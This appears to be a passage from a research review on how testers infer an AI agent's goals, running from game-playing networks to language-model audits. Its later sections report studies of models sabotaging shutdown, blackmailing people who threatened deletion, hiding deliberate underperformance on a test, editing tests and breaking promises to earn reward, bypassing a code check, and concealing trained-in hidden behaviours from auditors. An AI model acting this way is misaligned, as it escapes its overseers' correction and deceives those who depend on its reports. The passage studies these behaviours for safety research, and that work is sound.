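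The result also depends on which variables the tester counts as possible goals. Any policy that never randomises gets the maximum score for its own actions, so a tester who includes actions among the possible goals can mistakenly conclude that the agent values reaching for the key. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every measurement of agency depends on a frame of reference in this way. There is no agreed alternative. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), which calls a formal definition of intention an open problem, tests for commitment over time. Its "intention quotient" should stay high until the agent believes it has reached its goal or no longer can.

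### Habits that outlast their reasons

Psychologists faced a similar problem with animals. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes a typical experiment in which a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less desirable, for example by letting the rat eat its fill, and checks whether it still presses the lever when no food follows. The rat should stop if it was pressing to get food and continue if it was pressing out of habit.

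Habits tend to strengthen with training. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) simulates an agent whose action stops affecting its reward. The longer the agent had trained before this change, the more slowly it gave up the action, as animals did in experiments. A network that took keys in millions of training levels may likewise keep taking them without valuing them.

An agent can also adapt to one kind of change and not another. *Predictive representations* describes agents that store predictions of which states will follow from the present one. They adapt quickly when rewards change, but not when actions start to lead somewhere new. Such an agent might keep collecting keys after the tester changed the lock, even if it wanted only to open doors. It would stop if the open door lost its value, but a tester who only changed the lock would wrongly conclude that it valued keys.

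Arghal and colleagues instructed a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it took the key in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, it took the key in 17% of runs, so the key was mostly a means of reaching the square. But 75% of the suboptimal moves went towards the useless key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction did not fully override that association.

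They also gave the model two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it, and it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. This is weaker evidence that the model valued keys, because picking up the key took no extra steps and even a slight attraction could have decided which path it took. Langosco and colleagues looked for a similar attraction in game-playing networks in their keys-and-chests experiment.

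### Several ends at once

An agent may value the key both for itself and for opening the door. Suppose each is worth 0.5 to it. If fetching the key carries a penalty of 0.2, the agent takes it even when it doesn't fit the lock or the door is already open, and so appears to value only keys. If the penalty is 0.7, the agent takes the key only when it fits the lock and the door is closed, and so appears to value the key only as a means.

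The tester can separate the key's value from the door's by varying how much the agent must give up to get the key, for example by making the route to it longer. This agent would give up as much as 1 unit of value for a key that works and 0.5 for one that doesn't, so it values the door at the difference, 0.5. This assumes that the two values add. If the agent valued keys only when they opened something, the difference would include some of the key's value as well.

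### Means that serve almost any goal

Some means, such as avoiding shutdown, are useful for nearly every goal, so an agent's use of them reveals little about its goal. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) traces the discussion of such means to Omohundro, who in 2008 described self-protection as a drive of goal-directed systems, and to Bostrom, who in 2012 described self-preservation as a value that advanced agents would converge on.

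Suppose an agent resists shutdown while fetching coffee, and the tester then delivers the coffee. If the agent now accepts shutdown, staying on was probably a means to getting the coffee. If it still resists, it may value staying on for its own sake, or it may want to fetch coffee tomorrow or do something else the tester never listed. The tester can supply only the ends they have thought of. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* criticises both behavioural measures and probes of a model's internal states for assuming that goals can be listed.

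A tester can account for some ends they haven't listed by shortening the time the agent has to pursue them. The tester could offer the agent one extra minute of running in exchange for a small sacrifice. The agent could neither act nor learn during that minute, and it would certainly be shut down afterward. An agent that needs to be running only to achieve something else would have no use for the minute, whatever its goal, while one that values running for its own sake would make the sacrifice. The test works only if the agent believes the offer.

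*Instrumental Choices* (2026) instead varies whether such means help with a task and whether the rules allow them. Its tasks offer language-model agents tempting shortcuts, including resisting shutdown and acquiring resources. An agent that takes a shortcut only when it helps is probably treating it as a means, but we would expect the same pattern from an agent with almost any goal.

Training an agent to shut down can even lead it to avoid shutdown. Marklund and colleagues describe a case where a person wants an agent to switch itself off, but the learned reward function mistakenly rewards each step towards doing so. The agent may then stay on to keep repeating those steps.

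## Tests on trained game-playing agents

Most tests of what goal a trained network has learned use small games, because an experimenter can train a network on a known reward, fix its weights and then rearrange the game. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues published the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in such networks. They generally trained each network on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps, then tested it on levels that broke a pattern in the training levels.

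### Moving the coin

When the coin was no longer at the end of the level, the CoinRun networks mostly ran past it, but even a network that ignores coins picks up many of them by accident.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a network in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. With so many levels, the difference is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that the network had learned to pursue coins. The network had also learned to avoid monsters and lava, which could explain the difference.

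A fairer comparison changes only the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues trained their own CoinRun networks and then made the coin invisible. The networks earned almost the same reward as when the coin was visible, so seeing it barely affected where they went. Langosco and colleagues used a similar baseline and found that their networks missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it would, so those networks may have been weakly attracted to coins.

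Changing the training levels had a much larger effect. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of them, the network ran past it far less often in the test. Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and the resulting networks collected coins anywhere in the test levels. So networks of this kind can learn to find coins in unfamiliar places. But these networks were newly trained, so the original one may still have been unable to recognise a coin in the middle of a level.

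Armstrong and colleagues instead tried to resolve the ambiguity after training, using a proprietary algorithm. It compared the training images with images from 50 new levels, for which it had no reward information, and produced two candidate rewards, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A person could choose between them by looking at one high-scoring image for each. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. Some of this improvement may have come from training on levels with moved coins, since the original network was never trained on such levels.

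### When the actor and the critic disagree

A network that runs past the coin may have learned to go right or to reach the wall at the end of the level, because the coin was next to that wall in training. Langosco and colleagues tested which goal it had learned by making the wall permeable. A network whose goal was to reach the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through it. In all 114 runs in which the network reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

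The network's estimates of future reward suggest instead that the goal was the wall. Networks of this type have two outputs, which share the same visual layers. The actor chooses the next action, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, the critic's estimates help judge whether the actor's moves turned out better or worse than expected. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic's estimates for 950 images from various points in the levels. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no clear difference. In the runs with the permeable wall, the estimate was highest just before the network passed through.

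If the learned goal is the reward function that best predicts the network's choices, it is the actor's goal of moving right. The critic doesn't choose actions after training stops, and anyone who inferred the goal from its estimates would have wrongly predicted that the network would stay at the wall. If training resumed, the critic would matter again because its estimates would influence what the actor learned.

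The critic's high estimate may reflect a learned expectation of reward rather than a preference, because every training level had a coin beside the wall. It is also unclear whether the actor is trying to get as far right as possible or only has a habit of pressing "right", since both would take it through the wall.

### A maze network with two goals

In the first maze task, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, then put the cheese in random places. The trained mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. They also trained networks with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner. The larger the region, the better the mouse did at finding cheese elsewhere, but it still relied partly on location until the region was quite large.

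*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined one of these networks more closely. In training, the cheese had always been somewhere in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. In some test mazes the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the top-right corner, while in others it went to the cheese. Neither goal alone predicts this behaviour, and a tester who tried only a few mazes might have concluded that the mouse had either one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese between 122 positions, keeping the maze's walls and starting point fixed, some of their networks likewise found it in only some positions.

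### More keys than chests

The keys-and-chests task tests whether an agent has learned to pursue a means as a goal in itself. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was useful, then tested it on mazes with twice as many keys as chests. An agent whose only goal was to open chests would stop collecting keys once it had enough, because fetching more delays its reward, while an agent whose goal was to collect keys would collect them all.

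The trained network usually took detours to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

The network may also not have registered that it had enough keys, since it never had too many in training. Its attempts to reach the pictures suggest an attraction to anything that looks like a key, but they don't show whether it valued keys or only had a habit of approaching them. A maze with keys but no chests would rule out the explanation that it was collecting keys for the chests in front of it.

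### Following a misleading partner

Shah and colleagues found an example of goal misgeneralisation in an agent that other researchers had trained for a different purpose. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world, in an order that changed every episode. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. In training, it sometimes had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner and remember the order after the partner left.

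The candidate goals were visiting the spheres in the right order and following the partner. Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with one that always chose a wrong order. An agent with the goal of visiting the spheres in the right order should have followed the new partner at first, then responded to the penalties by searching for the right order. The trained agent kept following the partner and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

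The agent could observe its past rewards, so it had enough information to detect the problem. But it had never had a misleading partner in training and may not have learned that penalties meant it should stop following. Its behaviour therefore fits both a goal of following its partner and a mistaken belief that partners know the order. It moved skilfully around obstacles throughout this test, but it got stuck in another test, where the researchers turned its view upside down.

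In another experiment, Shah and colleagues changed only the length of the episodes, making them longer than in training. An agent on a grid gained 1 point for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it without a shield. It was trained in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always nearby. It could learn to prefer shields only while there were monsters, or all the time.

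The researchers then let the episodes run for 200 steps. The agent often destroyed all the monsters before the end, which made further shields useless. It still collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes, though fewer shields than it would have if it always preferred them. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200, so some monster-free periods in training were enough to correct the preference.

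An agent can also cause the environment change itself. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees that grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was unskilled, it needed to get better at chopping whether it was going to chop as fast as possible or sustainably. Once it was skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and received almost no reward for a long time before learning to chop sustainably. The agent kept learning throughout, so its later behavior doesn't show what its goal was when the trees ran out.

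### How a colour test can name the wrong feature

In the second maze task, Langosco and colleagues trained a network to reach a yellow line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 tests, not counting mazes where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. It therefore seemed to follow colour rather than shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found two problems with this conclusion. The first was that the game shrank each image before passing it to the network, which made lines disappear about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. The network may sometimes have gone to the gem because it couldn't see the line. They redrew the objects to remove this difference and used small mazes without dead ends, which made training about 60 times faster and let them train more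 than 1,000 networks and test them in over 10 million episodes.

The second problem was that a network receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and pure yellow appears equally in the red and green ones. A network can therefore learn to find a yellow line using only one of those two channels. In the green channel, on a black background, a green line looks exactly like a yellow one and a red line is invisible. The table shows what each kind of network should choose.

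| What the network follows | Yellow gem or red line | Yellow gem or green line | Red line or green line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Gem | Gem | No preference |
| Line shape | Red line | Green line | No preference |
| Lines in the red channel | Red line | Gem | Red line |
| Lines in the green channel | Gem | Green line | Green line |

A network that uses the green channel appears to follow colour in the first test and shape in the second. A tester who ran only one of these tests would get a clear but wrong answer, because the network uses neither of the two features being compared.

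Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 networks that differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's initial weights and training levels. On textured backgrounds, most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many preferred the line, while others preferred the gem. They then trained 100 more networks on black backgrounds and had them choose between a red line and a green line. These networks split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference.

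Across networks, the choice between the red and green lines explained 56% of the variation in the choice between the yellow gem and the red line. This supports the channel explanation but leaves 44% of the variation unexplained. One network preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem. It may have mainly followed shape, with a weaker preference for green.

To look for rarer differences, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 networks to reach a white line and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one network both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Tests on only a few networks would probably have missed that network. A developer who retrains a network with a new seed should repeat the tests, even if the reward and training procedure stay the same.

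### Testing every pair of objects

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports a much larger set of tests. Brown and Young trained 298 networks to reach objects, such as a red cross or a blue ring, in mazes. Some networks had the same goal object throughout training, and others had a second training stage with a different one. They then tested every network on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes for each pair. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that had never been part of a goal.

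Each object had a score for each network, and the difference between two objects' scores predicted how often the network would choose one over the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object a network would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. The predicted frequencies were off by about 9 percentage points on average. These networks therefore had fairly consistent preferences in situations they had never trained on, roughly as a softmax model of choice would predict.

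In contrast to the yellow-gem result, shape usually mattered more than colour, but the preference depended on the particular shape and colour. A network trained to reach a red cross strongly preferred crosses of other colours to red objects of other shapes, while one trained to reach a red diamond preferred red objects. Black had the weakest influence of any feature, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. A test with one shape and one colour therefore can't show whether a network generally follows shape or colour.

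Networks also kept goals from earlier training. A network trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still went for blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the network learned to value that feature more and new features less. For example, a network trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more, and crosses much less, than a network trained only on the red cross. A tester who knows only the most recent training reward may therefore overlook an important candidate goal.

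Brown and Young could predict much of this from the training history alone. Their model used 57 fitted parameters for all 298 networks and identified the preferred object about 88% of the time, again excluding near ties. Its errors were barely larger for training histories it hadn't been fitted to. But they trained only one network per history, so they couldn't measure how much preferences varied with the random seed.

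### Making a game easier

A low score in a changed game may mean only that the game has become harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) therefore mostly used changes that made games easier or that shouldn't make them harder for people. The researchers tested several kinds of trained agent on about 30 variations of 17 Atari games, and had 128 people play 15 games with one variation of each. People adapted far better than the agents, which all lost a significant part of their score.

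In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can work out the ball's height by watching the paddle. Blüml and colleagues made the opponent stand still whenever the ball was moving towards the agent. An agent that tracked the ball should have been unaffected, but trained agents did worse. Maps of which parts of the image influenced their actions had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which wrongly suggested that the agents were tracking the ball.

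This reveals which cue an agent uses, but not necessarily its goal. The agent may still be trying to return the ball while misjudging where it is. In CoinRun, by contrast, the network got safely to the end of the level, and its skilful behaviour served a different goal. The comparison with people shows only that a variation isn't hard for a person, not that an agent has the ability it requires.

### When revealing levels are rare in training

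A developer who finds that a network follows a proxy can add training levels where the proxy fails. Langosco and colleagues' result with 2% of levels suggests that a few may be enough, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that whether a few are enough depends on the task and on how training selects levels.

Suppose the possible returns range from 0 to 1, and training stops once a network's average return is within ε of the best possible. Let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, so that pursuing the proxy there can cost true reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if

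α ≤ ε

then some policy good enough to end training pursues the proxy perfectly in every level. For example, if 1% of levels are distinguishing, a mouse that ignores the cheese in all of them loses at most 0.01 on average. If training accepts a shortfall of 0.02, it can accept this mouse. The theorem doesn't say how likely training is to produce it.

They propose training instead on the levels with the greatest regret, or lost return. A mouse that ignores the cheese might lose 0.8 in a level with the cheese far from the corner. This method would keep selecting such levels until the mouse improved, even if they were rare at first. If training gets within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret, the network falls short on the true goal by at most ε on average, whatever mixture of the available levels it later faces. This guarantee requires that the available levels include those where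 the goals differ, and that the reward in them is correct.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both methods on three grid tasks, varying the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy from 0.001% to 10%. In two tasks, finding cheese that was usually in a corner and opening chests with keys, networks trained with ordinary random sampling pursued the proxy until the share reached about 10%. In the third, finding cheese that was usually on a dish, they stopped doing so at about 1%. The networks that failed still did well on the proxy goal, so they weren't simply incompetent.

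Selecting levels by regret usually made the networks pursue the true goal at lower shares of distinguishing levels. In the corner task, every version of the method worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced version, which edited levels to create similar ones and calculated the best possible return exactly, worked in all three tasks at every share above zero.

The simpler versions failed when distinguishing levels were too rare, because they could select only levels they had already encountered. When the original set contained no distinguishing levels, the method worked only if its edits could create them.

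The method could also fail by underestimating regret when the exact calculation was unavailable. It then had to estimate the best possible return in a level from the network's highest score there. Suppose a level has three chests, but the network has never opened more than one. If the network still opens one, its estimated regret is 0, although it could open two more, so the estimate gives no reason to select that level. In the keys-and-chests task, the version that edited levels did worse than random sampling when it relied on such estimates.

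*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) proposes a regret estimate that better identifies challenging levels, especially in large environments. A better estimate could remove this obstacle, but a level can be challenging because it requires more skill rather than because it separates two goals.

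## Tests on language models

A language model's environment consists mostly of text, so a tester can change it by editing a few words. The text may include a description of the situation, instructions, the consequences of success or failure, the people who will read the answer, and the tools the model can use. An environment intervention changes one of these and keeps the others the same. Because the model's answers vary, the tester runs both versions many times and compares how often the behaviour occurs in each.

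Suppose a model writes a program that passes all its tests. It may have been trying to make the program work, to follow the user's instructions, or to score well with the grader, the process that marks its output in training. In training, all three goals usually led to the same program. But if one of the tests contains a mistake, only a model trying to score well has a reason to write wrong code that passes, unless the user asked for passing tests above all. Testers often also consider whether the model is trying to stop further training from changing its present values, or is playing a character from the text it learned from, such as a loyal employee or a robot that resists being shut down.

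### Why a model warned investors

In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson asked the open model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email asking investors for money. The company's documents included a legal review, which disclosed that the main client was a government agency in Myanmar that used the product to track an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning to the email. Aditya and Gerson read its reasoning, listed the motives that might explain the warning, and edited the text to remove or weaken each motive.

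| Change to the text | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Review contains nothing worrying | 0% |
| Client tracks vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| No sentence saying that the workflow is automated | 51% |
| Review says that investors face no risk | 54% |
| Review says that the operations are lawful | 56% |
| Disclosure would probably ruin the company | 57% |
| Company's country is Sweden instead of Myanmar | 59% |
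| Several motives removed together | about 3% |

Ethical concern had the largest effect, but it left more than half of the warnings unexplained. The goal of protecting the company explained almost none of them, because a model with that goal should have kept quiet after reading that disclosure would ruin the company.

Some motives had a clear effect only after Aditya and Gerson removed others. With several motives already removed, changing the country to Sweden lowered the rate only from 18% to 13%. When they also removed the sign that the company was misrepresenting its client, the same change lowered it from 19% to 3%. As with Alice's three reasons for giving to charity, a tester who removed one motive at a time would have missed this pattern.

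The choice of reader mattered even more. With the same documents, the model gave the warning in 88% of emails to the board, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. If the model's main goal had been to expose the abuse, it would have had good reason to tell the reporter and the regulator. Aditya and Gerson conclude that it was protecting readers who might lose money. It could also have been including whatever each kind of reader normally expects to learn, since few people discuss a firm's clients with its landlord. An email to someone who has money at stake but would not expect such details might show which explanation is right.

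In another of their environments, a model took an easy maths test and then had to say whether it had noticed anything suspicious. In a note, "a previous instance" of the model explained that it had made the questions easy so that nobody could accurately assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. The open model DeepSeek R1 hid the tampering in 46.9% of runs. If it did this because it opposed such weapons, it should have hidden the tampering about as often whoever was responsible. But when the note came from a whistleblowing developer, the rate fell to 7.4%, while other models' rates fell by half at most.

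When the previous instance had tampered with the test just for fun, R1 hid the tampering in only one of 86 runs, which suggests that it understood the question to cover the note. R1 also doesn't seem to have trusted the previous instance more than the developer, because it expressed doubts about their notes at similar rates, 12.2% and 16.6%. Aditya and Gerson conclude that R1 wanted to be consistent with what it took to be its own past conduct. The note may also have worked as an example to copy, because R1's reasoning sometimes cited the previous instance's "no" as a precedent.

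### The dispute over shutdown

In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Three OpenAI models still sabotaged it in some runs when the prompt told them to allow the shutdown.

A model that resists shutdown while working on problems might value its own survival. It might instead be unsure whether the instruction to finish the problems or the instruction to allow the shutdown takes priority, because it can't follow both. Or it might act as if a grader were going to mark its answers. These explanations predict different responses to changes in the prompt.

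| Change to the prompt | Values survival | Unsure which instruction comes first | Wants a high mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown clearly takes priority | Still resists | Complies | May still resist |
| Marks depend on allowing shutdown | Still resists | Complies | Complies |
| Model "will never run again" | Resists more | No change | No change |

According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating models' motives, Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that resistance to shutdown disappeared when the prompt made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority. Schlatter and colleagues had tried four clearer wordings, the last of which put shutdown ahead of "literally any other instruction". These reduced resistance, but OpenAI's models still often disabled the shutdown script. For example, codex-mini prevented shutdown in 47% of runs despite being told to allow it even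 if the task was unfinished. Ambiguity in the prompt therefore explains some of the resistance, and how much depends on the exact wording.

The third change seems to support survival as the goal. When Schlatter and colleagues warned models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again if it shut down, every model tested resisted shutdown substantially more. But the researchers considered the warning unrealistic and thought the models probably took it as fiction. They also suggest that a model might be playing a character who is trying not to die, in which case a more dramatic warning would encourage the role-play.

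A commenter on their post tried the second change. Under the new prompt, models earned points for finishing the problems, but once a shutdown notice arrived, only shutting down earned points. o3, codex-mini and o4-mini at two settings avoided shutdown in one of 400 runs in total. Adding a warning much like "you will never run again" raised this to four of 400. This is strong evidence against a general survival drive in these models, since such a drive should persist when the scoring changes.

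This is weaker evidence that the models were trying to earn marks, because the commenter's prompt also removed some confusion by explaining more clearly how to submit answers and no longer using the word "task" in two senses. The commenter had refined the wording by testing it on o4-mini and codex-mini but not on o3, so o3's result is the most convincing.

The two sides now disagree less than they first seemed to. Ladish, who directs the organisation behind the original experiments, attributes the resistance to a strong drive to complete tasks rather than a survival drive, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*. It is still unclear whether the models' ultimate goal is to finish the task or to earn the mark for it.

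### Whether training makes models seek reward

A model that seeks a high mark and one that pursues what its developers intended behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They used further training rather than prompts, partly because a model might disbelieve a strange claim in a prompt or treat it as a test.

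They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one coding style and the developers prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences exchanged. The documents described only what each party wanted, so the models had no example of an AI system's behaviour to imitate. If f is a style, such as double quotation marks, the measure is

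gap = rate of f when the grader wants f − rate of f when the grader wants the opposite

The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows the developers, and zero for one that ignores both.

The test works only if the two parties have opposing preferences. In an earlier version, each set of documents described only one party's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership would support the law, and adopted the style. From its behaviour alone, it appeared to care about European law.

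Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of a capabilities-focused training run for o3 that included no safety training, and averaged the results over 14 kinds of coding task. The gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, though they should also have grown if the later models had only absorbed the documents better. The trend was clear on short programming problems and on a task involving a promise, but mixed on two other main sets of tasks.

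Another test was about honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership valued honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% broke the promise | 24% broke the promise |
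| Late | 87% broke the promise | 9% broke the promise |

Changing the model's belief about what the grader rewarded multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early stage and about 68 at the late stage. Before reading any documents, the late model broke the promise nearly as often as in the 87% condition. Its behavior therefore changed little when it learned that the grader rewarded finishing, but a great deal when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Both sets of documents made the early model break the promise less often, perhaps because both made honesty more salient.

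This is the best evidence so far that training can make a language model's choices depend on what it thinks earns reward. But it comes from one training run, and Højmark and colleagues tested altered copies of the original models. They didn't broadly check whether the extra training had changed anything besides the models' beliefs. Their measure also counts a model as reward-seeking whether it values high marks for their own sake or wants them so that training will leave its other values alone. Those two goals would lead to different choices only if marks no longer affected training or the model had another way to protect its values.

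### Audits with a known answer

Nobody knows o3's true goal, so Højmark and colleagues first tested their method on models whose goals they had chosen. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader over users. The original model had favoured the grader, and training had shifted this version towards users without reversing that preference. The method was therefore better at detecting the change from training than at identifying the party the model now favoured most.

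Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. On one style choice, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b had taken up reward-seeking more strongly. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so a gap of zero in a new model might just mean that the method had failed.

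In an audit, the investigator doesn't know what to look for. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. They instilled the behaviour in each model with either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model in one of two ways not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses.

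An investigator that could only chat with the model had the right behaviour among its ten guesses in 35.5% of runs. The most successful extra tool raised this to 58.0% by using another AI system to write many varied openings, which the model then continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Allowing ten guesses raises both figures. If each guess had an independent 5% chance of being right, at least one would be right 40% of the time.

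Success also depended on how the model learned its behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on descriptions of the behaviour. The tool helped much less on models trained on examples, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stricter training against confessing. This suggests that the investigator was often recovering text from the model's training instead of inferring a disposition from the model's choices. If a goal arises by accident in ordinary training, there may be no such text to recover.

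The investigator's success also depended on the situations it tried. Sheshadri and colleagues gave it transcripts from a standard set of scenarios, many about high-stakes sabotage. It then identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 when it could only chat. But it identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60.

Reading a model's internal activity may help when its behaviour doesn't reveal its goal. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread gave auditing agents a tool that turns this activity into text. The agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model introduced by Marks and colleagues, and found the root cause of its misalignment more often than agents using other methods. This is a harder test than most of AuditBench, which only requires auditors to name the behaviour. An auditor could correctly report that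 a model opposes AI regulation without knowing whether its goal is to reduce oversight of itself or it is repeating an opinion from its training.

### Inferring a reward from a model's answers

Some researchers have applied IRL to language models directly, treating the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. *IR³* (2026) compares a model before and after training with human feedback. It assumes that this training made responses more or less likely according to an unknown reward. If x is a prompt, y a response, π₀ the model before training and π the model afterwards, then with λ set to 1 the reward is

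R(x,y) = log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + log Z(x)

Suppose a polite and a rude reply were equally likely before training, and the polite one has a probability of 80% afterwards. The polite reply then has log 4, or about 1.39, more reward. If the polite reply had a probability of 80% both before and after training, the two replies would have the same reward, even though the model clearly favours the polite one. The method therefore recovers what the feedback added, which may be only part of what the model now pursues.

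The term log Z(x) can take any value for each prompt without changing the model's choice between replies to that prompt. Cao and colleagues found a similar free number for each state. Because log Z(x) could have any value, the method can't show which prompts the model would prefer to receive.

*Insights from the Inverse* (2024) inferred rewards from two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, trained to avoid toxic language. In one case, seven inferred reward models separated toxic from non-toxic sentences about equally well, although their weights and average scores differed. The paper presents this as a strength because it offers several interpretations of human preferences, but it also leaves unclear which goal the model learned. For example, if every toxic sentence in the data contained a swear word, a penalty for swearing and a penalty for cruelty would fit equally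 well.

*Learning from Failures* (2025) argues that earlier attempts inherited this ambiguity by treating all pairs of responses alike. Its method gives failures a special role in learning the reward and reports sharper, more stable results. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) keeps a probability for each possible reward and tracks how the probabilities narrow as evidence arrives. It also trains a model on the inferred reward, which can expose a bad reward, but two rewards that agree on all the prompts will both pass this check.

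### When an edit changes several things

Moving a coin can also change its distance from an enemy, and editing a prompt usually has even more side effects. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would help an older model solve maths problems. It often copied the answers to its practice problems into the prompt. Kimi stopped doing this when the software made it write down after each turn whether it risked doing so. The essay concludes that the model used poor judgement and did not mean to cheat. But a model could also infer from the question that someone disapproves and may be checking, so one that wanted a high score could have stopped for that reason.

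The essay also describes an experiment by Hopman and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. The blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18% when they removed an instruction to consider what the model's situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The instruction may have drawn the model's attention to the threat, or the model may have read it as an order to protect those goals. Removing the instruction removes both possible influences, so the drop doesn't show which one mattered.

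Edits with the same meaning can have different effects. In one version of Aditya and Gerson's email test, the product helped relocate people for government building projects. A general statement that this was lawful reduced warnings from 62% to 33%, while a statement citing specific laws reduced them only to 46%. Aditya and Gerson don't know why the general statement had the larger effect. A tester who had tried only one wording would have misjudged how much legality mattered.

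One remedy is to test many edits. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds unexpected behaviour in a model's responses and runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case. In one case, a model misstated the range of a random-number function, and renaming the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed how often it made the mistake. The system also writes an explanation of each behaviour, but Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured effects of the edits and don't treat the explanations as ground truth, because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

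In its evaluation, *Would this change your answer?* counts an edit as having an effect only if it changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change is at most 15. It leaves out edits in between. This wide margin is sensible with 30 responses to each prompt, since chance alone typically produces differences of about 13 points when the true rate is near 50%. But it also excludes many of the moderate effects that mattered in the email test.

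Another remedy is to vary one thing gradually. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports a task in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to add a checking tool to some code and save its work. Errors already in the code blocked it from saving, and in 13% of runs it bypassed the check, against its instructions. This rate fell smoothly as the number of errors to fix fell, as we would expect if the model wanted to avoid effort. A misunderstanding is a less likely explanation, because the model never said that the errors should stay when the researchers described the situation in the third person.

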